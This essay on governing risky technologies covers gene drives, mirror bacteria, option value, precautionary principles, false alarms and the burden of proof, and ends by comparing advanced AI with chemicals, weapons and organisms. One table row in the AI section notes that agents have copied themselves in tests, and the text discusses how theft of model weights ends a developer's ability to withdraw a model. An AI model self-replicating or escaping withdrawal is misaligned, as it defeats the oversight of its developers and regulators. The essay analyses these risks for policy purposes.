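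Mosquitoes cross borders, so a release approved by one country can spread to its neighbours. The main treaty forum is the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members set up their first expert group on synthetic biology in 2014. At the 2024 meeting in Cali, governments welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene-drive organisms case by case, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research. In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a separate body, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing engineered organisms into the wild, as Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) reports.

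At talks in Nairobi in the summer of 2026, governments disagreed over who should assess engineered organisms. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania wanted a new expert group, which Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), writing in *CBD* for a campaign group that favours strict oversight, report that the expert group would have developed a common method for assessing the benefits and harms of synthetic biology, and that opponents offered a text calling the group unnecessary. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) records that even the word "voluntary" was disputed in the draft plan on training and technology.

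The treaty's members met again in Yerevan that October and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment of living modified organisms, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). National authorities still decide whether to permit a particular release. Under the treaty's Cartagena Protocol, an exporter generally needs a country's consent before first sending it a living modified organism for release. When an organism crosses a border by itself, the protocol requires the country of origin to notify and consult neighbours that may be affected, but gives them no veto over the original release.

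## Can a danger be assessed before the thing exists?

Researchers can study gene drives in caged mosquitoes, but they cannot observe a mirror bacterium because nobody has made one. It would be a cell whose proteins, DNA and other molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create it. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to build one.

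### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but no rotation turns one into the other. Chemists call this property chirality. It matters whenever one chiral molecule has to fit another. Carvone, for example, smells of spearmint in one form and caraway in the other, because smell receptors are chiral too. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. Some simple substances, such as water and carbon dioxide, are achiral, meaning they are identical to their mirror images.

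A cell made entirely of mirror-image molecules should work as well as an ordinary one, as long as it interacts only with achiral or mirror-image substances. Evolution could not produce such a cell, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992. Ting Zhu runs one of the field's leading laboratories, at Westlake University in China. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far, according to Zhu (2025). Since 2016 the group has also been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and Zhu expects that to take years more. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from separate molecules.

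*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that no working mirror organism exists yet. Adamala and colleagues think the ability to make one is at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Zhu gives no date and considers the goal well beyond present science.

### Could a mirror bacterium feed itself?

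Most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium. But many ordinary bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well in the laboratory on achiral nutrients alone, which have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues infer that mirror versions of these bacteria would too. This inference seems sound, because the two kinds of cell would be equivalent in such a medium. They also believe that many natural environments, including the bodies of animals, contain enough achiral nutrients, and that engineers could enable mirror bacteria to use other nutrients as well. It is much less certain how a mirror cell would fare against competitors that can use more of the nutrients around them.

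Biologists can test part of this without making a mirror cell, because an ordinary bacterium given mirror-image food is in the same position as a mirror bacterium given ordinary food. In slides on the National Academies' website, a critic describes such a test on *Acinetobacter baylyi*, which grew very poorly. But the critic calls this species an extreme example and says few studies have compared growth rates this way.

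A mirror bacterium that grew slowly could still spread, because, like any other organism, it only has to multiply faster than it dies. Whether it would spread therefore depends on what would kill the cells.

### Would anything eat or infect it?

The strongest part of the argument about natural enemies concerns phages, the viruses that kill a large share of the world's bacteria. A phage has to attach to chiral molecules on a cell's surface and then use the cell's machinery to copy itself, and neither step should work on a mirror cell.

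The argument is weaker for protists, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. Adamala and colleagues first say mirror bacteria would likely evade many predators, but later say only that the bacteria "may be resistant" to them. According to the critic's slides, some protists filter their food without distinguishing between kinds of prey. A protist that caught a mirror cell would still have to digest it, but the critic adds that protists have enzymes for bacterial cell walls, which already contain both left- and right-handed amino acids. The critic also quotes Adamala and colleagues' 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which acknowledges that biologists do not fully understand how any protist finds, swallows and kills its prey.

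### Would the immune system respond?

Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Much of this defence depends on chiral molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the enzymes that cut up foreign proteins so that immune cells can recognise them, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues infer that the immune response to a whole mirror bacterium would be severely impaired.

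At a National Academies workshop in September 2025, James Smith, one of the authors, said that people born without a single important immune pathway often die young, so failures in several pathways might be worse. But the microbes that kill these patients are often well suited to living in human bodies. A mirror bacterium's toxins and attachment molecules would mostly not fit human cells, so the critic predicts in the slides that it would be a poor pathogen. Adamala and colleagues argue that it might not need working toxins or attachment molecules if the immune system did not stop it from multiplying.

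Others doubt that the immune system would overlook a mirror bacterium. A bacterium's surface carries glycans, sugar chains that vary more in handedness than proteins do. Zhu therefore suggests that a whole mirror cell might provoke a stronger immune response than purified mirror proteins. Many animals also make small molecules that kill bacteria through electric charge, which does not depend on handedness.

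Timothy Hand, an immunologist and co-author of the warning, was once unconcerned because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Hand changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps of the immune response. The cells that first detect and seize an invader use chiral molecules, and if those cells fail, the body may never start making antibodies. This answers the point about antibodies better than the one about glycans. According to the National Academies' proceedings, nobody has tested whether the body would make antibodies that recognise the surface proteins of a mirror cell.

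### Could anyone stop it from spreading?

Adamala and colleagues expect that animals could carry mirror bacteria between environments, and that the bacteria would evolve as they spread. Engineers could make the cells depend on a substance found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard. Early versions of the weakened bacteria from the Asilomar era survived this way. Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, because once a contained strain existed, someone could remove its safeguards.

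Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat the world's soils and wild animals. *Beyond the immune system* (Wang, 2026) raised the same problem at an immunology conference. This part of the argument is strong, but it matters only if mirror bacteria can multiply outdoors.

The authors are less confident about the later steps in the chain. They consider it likely that mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences, but say only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. The abstract of the technical report goes further, calling it "plausible, even likely" that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked and infect an unprecedented range of hosts.

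The four premises (feeding, escape from predators, immune evasion and unstoppable spread) are related, so their odds cannot simply be multiplied together, as they can for the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet. Predators and immune systems both use chiral molecules to recognise and break down bacteria, so if one defence failed, the other would be more likely to fail too. The danger also does not require all four premises to hold, because bacteria that animals could fight off might still disrupt life in soils and oceans.

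### The evidence dilemma

The most direct way to test whether mirror bacteria are dangerous would be to make some, but that would create the hazard. NIH scientists ran a similar test in the 1970s, when they fed mice bacteria that carried a tumour virus's DNA, but they could contain that experiment, and even a leak would have released only a mouse virus. Even partial tests can bring mirror bacteria closer, because more realistic immune experiments need larger and more complex mirror molecules, and learning to make those removes an obstacle to making the bacteria. Wang's session discussed how to study the immune response safely without advancing mirror life.

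Researchers have proposed assessing the danger of mirror bacteria by studying their components separately. Adamala and colleagues favour open, international research on how mirror molecules affect the immune system and on ways to detect mirror bacteria, provided that nobody makes the bacteria or their key precursors. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or in organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues. Researchers could also safely feed mirror nutrients to ordinary bacteria to learn how mirror bacteria would grow on ordinary nutrients. They can't use the same method to study the immune system, because they would need a mirror-image mouse.

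Such studies would be better at weakening the argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous than at proving it. If many kinds of ordinary bacteria starved on mirror versions of the nutrients in soil and blood, mirror bacteria would look much less likely to spread. But if mice had no immune response to a mirror protein, they might still respond to a whole mirror cell that carried glycans and damaged their tissues. Tests of separate parts can miss what happens when the parts act together, just as chemists who studied chlorine's reactions in gases missed its reactions on cloud particles.

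The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the missing evidence. In the slides, the critic calls for much more research before anyone considers a moratorium. Adamala and colleagues say nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but don't specify what evidence would be enough. The chemist Jack Szostak, who signed the warning, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that experiments should come first. He would then consider policies that slow or block attempts to make mirror bacteria without restricting useful research.

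### Where should researchers stop?

Two other signatories worked with three ethicists and philosophers on a more detailed scheme. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but worry that a vague ban would discourage useful work. They propose five possible stopping points where scientists and the public would reassess the risks and benefits before anyone went further.

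| Possible stopping point | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome built from scratch | stops work very early | also stops useful research on ordinary proteins |
| A mirror ribosome | easy to recognise, and a mirror cell could not live without one | would also help in making drugs |
| A membrane or wall around mirror machinery | easy to recognise, and there is no cell without one | so near the end that people who have invested in the work may not stop |
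| A mirror cell that cannot reproduce | no uncontrolled growth | little reason to make one if the next step is forbidden |
| A mirror cell that can live only in a laboratory | should not survive an accidental release | others could remove the restriction |

Devaraj and colleagues leave the choice open but suggest the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now. They want a line that people recognise at once and that has moral weight, like the one between treating a patient's own cells and altering genes that children will inherit. They say this line has held for 50 years, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had crossed it by implanting edited embryos. A clear line makes violations obvious, which may deter most scientists but does not stop a determined one.

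Zhu would instead put the checkpoint at the point when researchers first assemble biological parts into an ordinary cell that can reproduce. He argues that a mirror version would be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to write rules. He also wants mirror ribosomes because they could speed up the search for new drugs. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the warning, draws the line at the mirror ribosome because she thinks the remaining path to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. If she is right, rules written after a mirror ribosome exists could come too late. She and Zhu disagree mainly about how much time would pass between a milestone and a mirror bacterium.

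Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told the National Academies workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a disguised ban. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* presents a moratorium that would meet her objection because it includes "evidence gates", which are scientific milestones set in advance that trigger a new assessment.

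### What has happened since the warning

In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the danger. In a draft report that July, a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, proposed a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Ornes reports that UNESCO has since recommended a moratorium, though Charo points out that nobody could enforce it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other major charities have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

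The proceedings of the National Academies' workshop, published in 2026, record individual opinions, not a consensus. Participants disagreed widely about how the immune system would respond to mirror cells and whether the cells could survive outdoors. One thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief that highlighted the dangers.

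That July the policy institute RAND published a plan for the US government, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Kalra and colleagues doubt that governments can adjust their rules as the science develops, because there are few reliable warning signs and, by the time an experiment first succeeds, it might already be too late to contain the result. They want the United States to seek an understanding with China first, share its research openly and promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. They argue that secrecy could provoke the competition it was meant to guard against. The strategy is not new evidence that the scientists' warning is correct, because it takes that warning as sufficient reason to plan.

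*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the 2024 warning as a call for a moratorium on mirror life research. That description is too broad, because Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. The paper also reports that AI models still make limited predictions about mirror molecules because there is little training data.

### Would the case have gone the same way otherwise?

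Researchers rarely warn against their own goal. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The biologist John Glass, who attended, told Ornes that everybody "thought this was cool" and that no immunologist was in the room. Adamala shared one of the resulting grants.

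In a 1992 letter to *Science*, two chemists wrote that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack by ordinary life, according to slides from the National Academies workshop. Nobody studied the danger thoroughly for about 30 years. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation looking for catastrophic biological risks, began paying Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity. In 2022 he took his concerns about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in his reasoning, and none of them could. A larger group then spent months trying to refute the claim through argument, without experiments on mirror cells.

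The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith leads and which paid for the National Academies workshop. These ties are a reason to want people without them to test the warning, though they don't make it wrong. Zhu has an interest too, because his laboratory makes the molecules whose study he defends.

Giving up mirror bacteria also meant losing very little. A patent search for the National Academies workshop found 46 results in the United States and 17 in China, even with search terms that covered mirror molecules as well as cells. Adamala and colleagues note that chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

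There is much less agreement about the mirror ribosome, which drug researchers have a reason to want. This suggests the same evidence would have met more resistance if mirror bacteria had been profitable. George Church, another signatory, told Harvard Magazine that earlier limits on recombinant DNA and stem cell research had backfired because private companies continued the work without federal money. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a drug company that builds mirror life and promises to keep it contained.

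## How much evidence should be enough to hold a technology back?

Scientists could give up mirror bacteria on the basis of an argument because almost nobody would be worse off without them. Most technologies bring benefits as soon as people use them, so holding one back means losing those benefits whether or not the danger is real. People then have to decide how much evidence of harm justifies that loss.

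### The value of waiting

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but any use of it carries a 10% chance of an irreversible loss of 150. Deploying it now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5 on average, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which weights each outcome by its probability.

Now suppose researchers can find out during the first period whether the technology is dangerous. If everyone waits, they lose the first period's benefit. There is then a 90% chance that the technology proves safe and yields 10 in the second period, and a 10% chance that they abandon it. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 5.

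The difference comes from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. People who leave a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but they cannot restore it after flooding it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict irreversible development of wild land somewhat, even if nobody minds taking risks. Claude Henry published a similar result that year.

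Economists call the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In the example, waiting and learning is worth 9, and all of that is quasi-option value because waiting without learning is worth nothing. Deploying in the second period without having learned anything would bring 10 − 15 = −5, so people would do better never to deploy. Waiting and learning is worth only 4 more than deploying at once, so 4 is the most they should pay for the research.

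The answer changes if one of the three ingredients is missing. If only deployment can reveal the danger, people learn nothing by waiting, so deploying now is better. If use reveals the danger early enough for people to stop before the loss occurs, deploying now is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

| What people can learn | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Research alone reveals whether there is a danger | 5 | 9 |
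| Only deployment reveals it | 5 | 0 |
| Deployment reveals it in time to prevent the loss | 19 | at most 10 |

Research is rarely perfect, and if it detected a real danger only 60% of the time, waiting would be worth 3.4, less than deploying at once. It would have to detect a real danger about 71% of the time for waiting to be the better choice. That is hard to achieve when the harm may come through a pathway the research omits. For example, more guinea pig tests of CFC-12 would have delayed its sale without making anyone more likely to discover the threat to ozone.

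### How the stakes set the standard of proof

The same arithmetic shows how likely a harm must be before people should hold a technology back. The threshold is

probability = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

When research can settle the question, a false alarm loses 10 in benefits during the delay. A miss produces a net loss of 130, which is the loss of 150 minus the benefits of 20. The threshold is therefore 10/140, or about 7%. If the only alternative to deploying now is never deploying, a false alarm loses all 20 in benefits and the threshold rises to 20/150, or about 13%. If the possible loss were 1,500 instead of 150, a delay for research would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.7%.

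No single amount of evidence is right for every technology. The European Environment Agency describes a range of standards, from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. It regards the choice of standard as political because that choice determines who bears the consequences of a mistake.

A sensible rule will also produce many false alarms. In the example, waiting is the better choice at a 10% probability of danger, even though nine times out of ten the danger does not exist. Most flags in chemical screening are false for a related reason. A false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the people who raised it decided badly.

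But the formula requires a probability, and there may be no good way to estimate one for a new kind of harm. Precautionary principles are meant to guide decisions in that situation.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This does not settle whether a 10% chance of harm is enough to delay the technology in the example.

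Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law. They say this principle obliges states to regulate the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. They note general agreement that the risk is not zero. But very few activities have zero risk, so governments would still need to decide how much regulation the evidence justifies.

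Strong precaution bars an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this, since it would stop activities whose potential harmful effects people do not fully understand. In the example, strong precaution leads to the best choice if research can reveal the truth, but if only deployment can, the technology stays banned permanently and people give up an average gain of 5.

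In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes two narrower principles. The first is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. This principle turns Arrow and Fisher's reasoning into a rule for regulators. The second is that for catastrophic harm, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case.

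*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for the second principle. People sometimes underestimate the expected harm from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty in Knight's sense, where they can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

When the odds are unknown, one possible rule is to compare only the worst outcome of each option. In the example, the worst outcome is −130 for deploying now and 0 for waiting until research is complete, so people following the rule would wait. They would wait even if the true chance of harm were one in a billion. The rule therefore makes sense only when people cannot estimate the odds and have some reason to take the worst case seriously.

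### Is ruin a special case?

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, would apply strong precaution only where ruin is possible. Ruin is a loss that allows no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or humanity going extinct. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would ban any action with a suspected risk of severe global harm unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local.

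They argue first that small risks add up. If each of n activities has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each activity carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of ruining a society, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 activities and 63% after 10,000. A society that keeps accepting such risks because each one is small will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

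Their second argument is about duration. They measure harm by adding up the damage for as long as it lasts, so permanent ruin counts as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which outweighs every finite benefit. In the threshold formula, an infinite loss from a miss lowers the required probability to zero.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that people who distrust a scientific model, such as a climate model, should want more caution rather than less, because wider uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. This is a good point when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit.

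The argument about repetition holds only if the risks do not shrink. If the first activity had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000. But the argument is still a good reason not to judge each risk alone.

The argument from infinity also applies to bans, because a ban could lead to ruin if, for example, the banned technology would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so an assessor cannot use the calculation to choose between them. The assessor also cannot avoid the problem by showing that the risk is exactly zero, because any safety argument may be flawed, as Ord and colleagues pointed out. Taleb and colleagues reply that they mean only "genuine" risks, and that some risks can be treated as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of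 natural variations. That is reasonable, but it leaves open the original question of how much evidence makes a risk genuine.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" would leave small-scale nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis, because its dangers are well studied and mostly local, and put severe limits on genetically modified organisms, because they can spread uncontrollably. The distinction is useful, but the paper treats all modified crops alike, even though creeping bentgrass is much harder to contain than maize. It also says that nobody tests the ecological effects of modified organisms before release, which overlooks field trials. A defender of the paper could answer that no trial shows what happens worldwide.

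Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially since the mid-1990s without a global catastrophe. But 30 safe years only show, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk is below about 10%. Whether a particular crop can spread is much better evidence of its risk.

### The costs of precaution

Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution is paralysing because inaction has risks too. If regulators had demanded proof in 1930 that CFC-12 was safe, people would have kept poisonous refrigerants in their homes, and the same demand around 1990 could have blocked the substitutes for CFCs.

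Hansen and Tickner describe a similar conflict over cured meat in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites, preservatives that can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal, and no single known substitute did everything they did. The Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Residual nitrite in cured meat later fell to about a fifth of its earlier level.

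Supporters of precaution reply that regulators should always compare a product's dangers with those of its alternatives. This answers the objection but changes the rule, because regulators who make this comparison no longer ban everything that nobody has proved safe.

Delaying a beneficial technology can also lead to deaths. If a gene drive could halve deaths from malaria, each year of delay would mean about 305,000 more deaths. Supporters of delay can say that governments can end a moratorium but cannot recall a self-sustaining drive. That is a good reason to value keeping the option open, but the deaths in the meantime are irreversible too. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique, and a delay can preserve flexibility while causing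 losses of the second kind.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often warn that it would lead governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim by collecting 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and checked each case against scientific reviews, giving priority to those by international bodies.

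They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Their list of cases divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | ozone loss, acid rain |
| Unresolved | 32 | mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
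| Regulators never acted | 11 | measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The list includes ozone loss, which shows how unreliable some of the accusations were. That entry came from a book published in 1994, nine years after Farman's group reported the Antarctic ozone hole.

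#### The four confirmed cases

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the head of the disease control agency and a few colleagues reportedly thought distributing it would then take too long.

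About 40 million people received the swine flu vaccine before the government suspended the programme. By mid-December the government had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter.

The other three false alarms did less damage. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now generally agree that it does not cause it in people. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies found harmful effects, and further approvals did not come until the 1980s. The World Health Organization judged irradiated food safe in 1981. After southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed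 much of the American maize crop in 1970, the Department of Agriculture planned for extra planting the next year, but the disease came back in a much milder form.

Hansen and Tickner argue that officials could not have known that the danger from saccharin or swine flu was not real. This seems fair for saccharin, but for swine flu they note that a small British experiment had already suggested the virus was mild, and that the government gave dissenting views too little attention.

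#### What the count leaves out

The strict definition keeps the number of false alarms low. No government banned the MMR vaccine, so the fear that it caused autism does not count as one, even though vaccination rates fell in Britain. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of regulation, but an estimate of all the harm false alarms do should include it.

The unresolved cases make a larger difference. If all 32 turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% to 41% of the list. That is unlikely, but proving something harmless is very difficult. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer.

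A real risk can also be overregulated. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, say critics worry about both excessive rules for minor risks and rules for imaginary ones, but the definition of a false positive covers only the latter.

When regulators act and no harm appears, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether they prevented the harm or there was no danger. The 1976 swine flu was an exception because the virus disappeared worldwide, which vaccinations in the United States could not explain.

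Most of the 88 cases came from a few works by critics, so they are not a random sample of regulations and cannot show how often regulators are wrong. Of the four confirmed cases, only food irradiation involved holding back a new technology, and none involved persistent global harm. The study gives good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, but it does not justify Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

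### Who should carry the burden of proof?

In its 2001 review of case studies, the European Environment Agency documented the opposite mistake, with many examples of authorities ignoring early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. However, they mostly chose cases that had gone badly, so the collection cannot show how often ignored warnings were correct.

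Regulators sometimes acted quickly once people were visibly hurt. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, four to seven cases were enough to prompt action on each of three substances: the drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. The cases were very rare cancers for DES and vinyl chloride, and reduced sperm counts for DBCP. A slow thinning of the ozone layer does not produce a similar cluster of patients.

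With CFCs, the burden of proof fell on the critics. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone, but it did not announce a phase-out until 1988. Johnson & Johnson, which used the gases in its spray cans, gave them up in 1977.

Who benefits from slow research also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a product stays on sale while scientists study it, its maker gains from continued doubt. The European Environment Agency calls the result "paralysis by analysis". If the product stays off the market until the results are in, as in the worked example, its maker wants the research finished quickly.

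For systemic risks, it therefore seems right to require the maker to produce the evidence. But regulators should say in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, when only deployment could show whether a technology is safe, the burden of proof amounts to a permanent ban.

### Who should pay for the study, and who should do it?

Manufacturers who must prove that their own products are safe have an incentive to conclude that they are. Producers of leaded petrol held a near-monopoly on research into its effects from the 1920s until the 1970s, according to the European Environment Agency. In 1966 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured lead pollution, told the US Congress that health agencies were betraying their duty by working with industry to decide whether the public was in danger.

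Public money does not automatically fill the gap. Over two decades, the EU spent 28.5 billion euros on research in nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and about 3% of that went to studying hazards. The US Department of Agriculture spent 1.8 billion dollars on biotechnology research between 1992 and 2002, including 1% on studying risks. Outside scientists may also lack access to the product. In 2009, 26 American academics complained that seed companies' control over modified seeds was holding up their research.

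In the earlier cases, assessors with a stake in the result often measured correctly but asked too narrow a question. CFC-12 was safe to breathe, but it damaged the ozone layer. The National Institutes of Health, which both funded and supervised genetic engineering, tested carefully for infection, but a court found that it had neglected the possible spread of ice-minus bacteria. Hansen and Tickner cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's explanation that such assessors tend to underestimate a technology's risk partly because they usually treat the risk from any hazard they have not identified as zero.

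However, independent reviewers can still miss important risks. The 1975 committee on nuclear war had no product to sell, but it overlooked the effects of smoke from fires. Industry funding also does not always make a study unreliable. CFC producers paid for the AFEAS reviews, which still reported that the substitutes for CFCs would warm the climate.

These cases suggest that makers should pay for the research, while someone else chooses the questions and the researchers and publishes the results. Outsiders also need access to the product so they can test for harms missing from the original list.

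The agency also favours assurance bonds, which the economist Robert Costanza has promoted. A developer deposits enough money to cover the worst plausible damage and gets it back as research shows that the damage is unlikely or smaller than feared. This gives the developer a reason to pay for good research, and the regulator doesn't need to know how likely the damage is. Bonds work best for harms such as oil spills, where money can pay for much of the clean-up. The worst case of a systemic harm may cost more than any company owns, and money could not reverse the damage.

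## Where does AI resemble chemicals, weapons and organisms, and where does it not?

Staged release, screening and proof of safety were developed for chemicals, weapons and organisms. Whether these safeguards would work for advanced AI depends on how much it has in common with those things. An AI model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands on a computer.

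| Property | CFCs | Nuclear war | Engineered organisms | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50 to 100 years in the air | soot stays up for years | days for weakened bacteria, indefinite for some gene drives | none after withdrawal, or indefinite once others hold copies |
| Reach | whole atmosphere | possibly the whole world | wherever the organism can live | wherever there are suitable computers |
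| Replication | none | none | yes | people copy models, and agents have done so in tests |
| Latency | decades | weeks for the cold | many generations | seconds to decades, depending on the harm |
| Reversibility | slow | slow for climate, none for lives | easy for maize, probably impossible for a self-sustaining drive | depends on who holds the copies |
| Knowledge of the mechanism | poor in 1930, good by 1990 | good for climate, poor for fires | partial | poor |
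| Natural precedent | small natural amounts of chlorine | volcanoes, wildfires | existing species | none that matches well |
| Ease of measurement | good, in Dobson units | good for sunlight, poor for soot | fairly good | fair for skills, poor for effects on society |
| Motive to proceed | strong until substitutes appeared | strong for building weapons | weak for mirror bacteria, strong against malaria | very strong |

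AI probably compares worst with the other technologies in how strong the motive to proceed is. Biologists gave up mirror bacteria because they lost little by doing so. CFC producers resisted giving up their product for more than a decade, even though its best-known use was in spray cans. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect the geopolitical benefits of AI to make governments reluctant to regulate it.

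Several other entries for AI are ranges, because the word covers things that differ as much as a maize field and a gene drive.

### A model behind a company's interface

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let people use the model through a website or programming interface. They can withdraw such a model within a day. The closest earlier case is a trial of modified maize in most of Europe, where farmers can end the trial by destroying the plants.

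Withdrawing a model does not remove what people have already made with it, and rivals may have trained their own models on its answers. Withdrawal also becomes harder as people come to depend on the model, which Collingridge would have expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A company that relies on its model this much could still switch it off, but it would have a strong reason not to.

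The comparison also assumes that the weights stay where they are. If someone steals them, the company can no longer withdraw the model.

### A model with open weights

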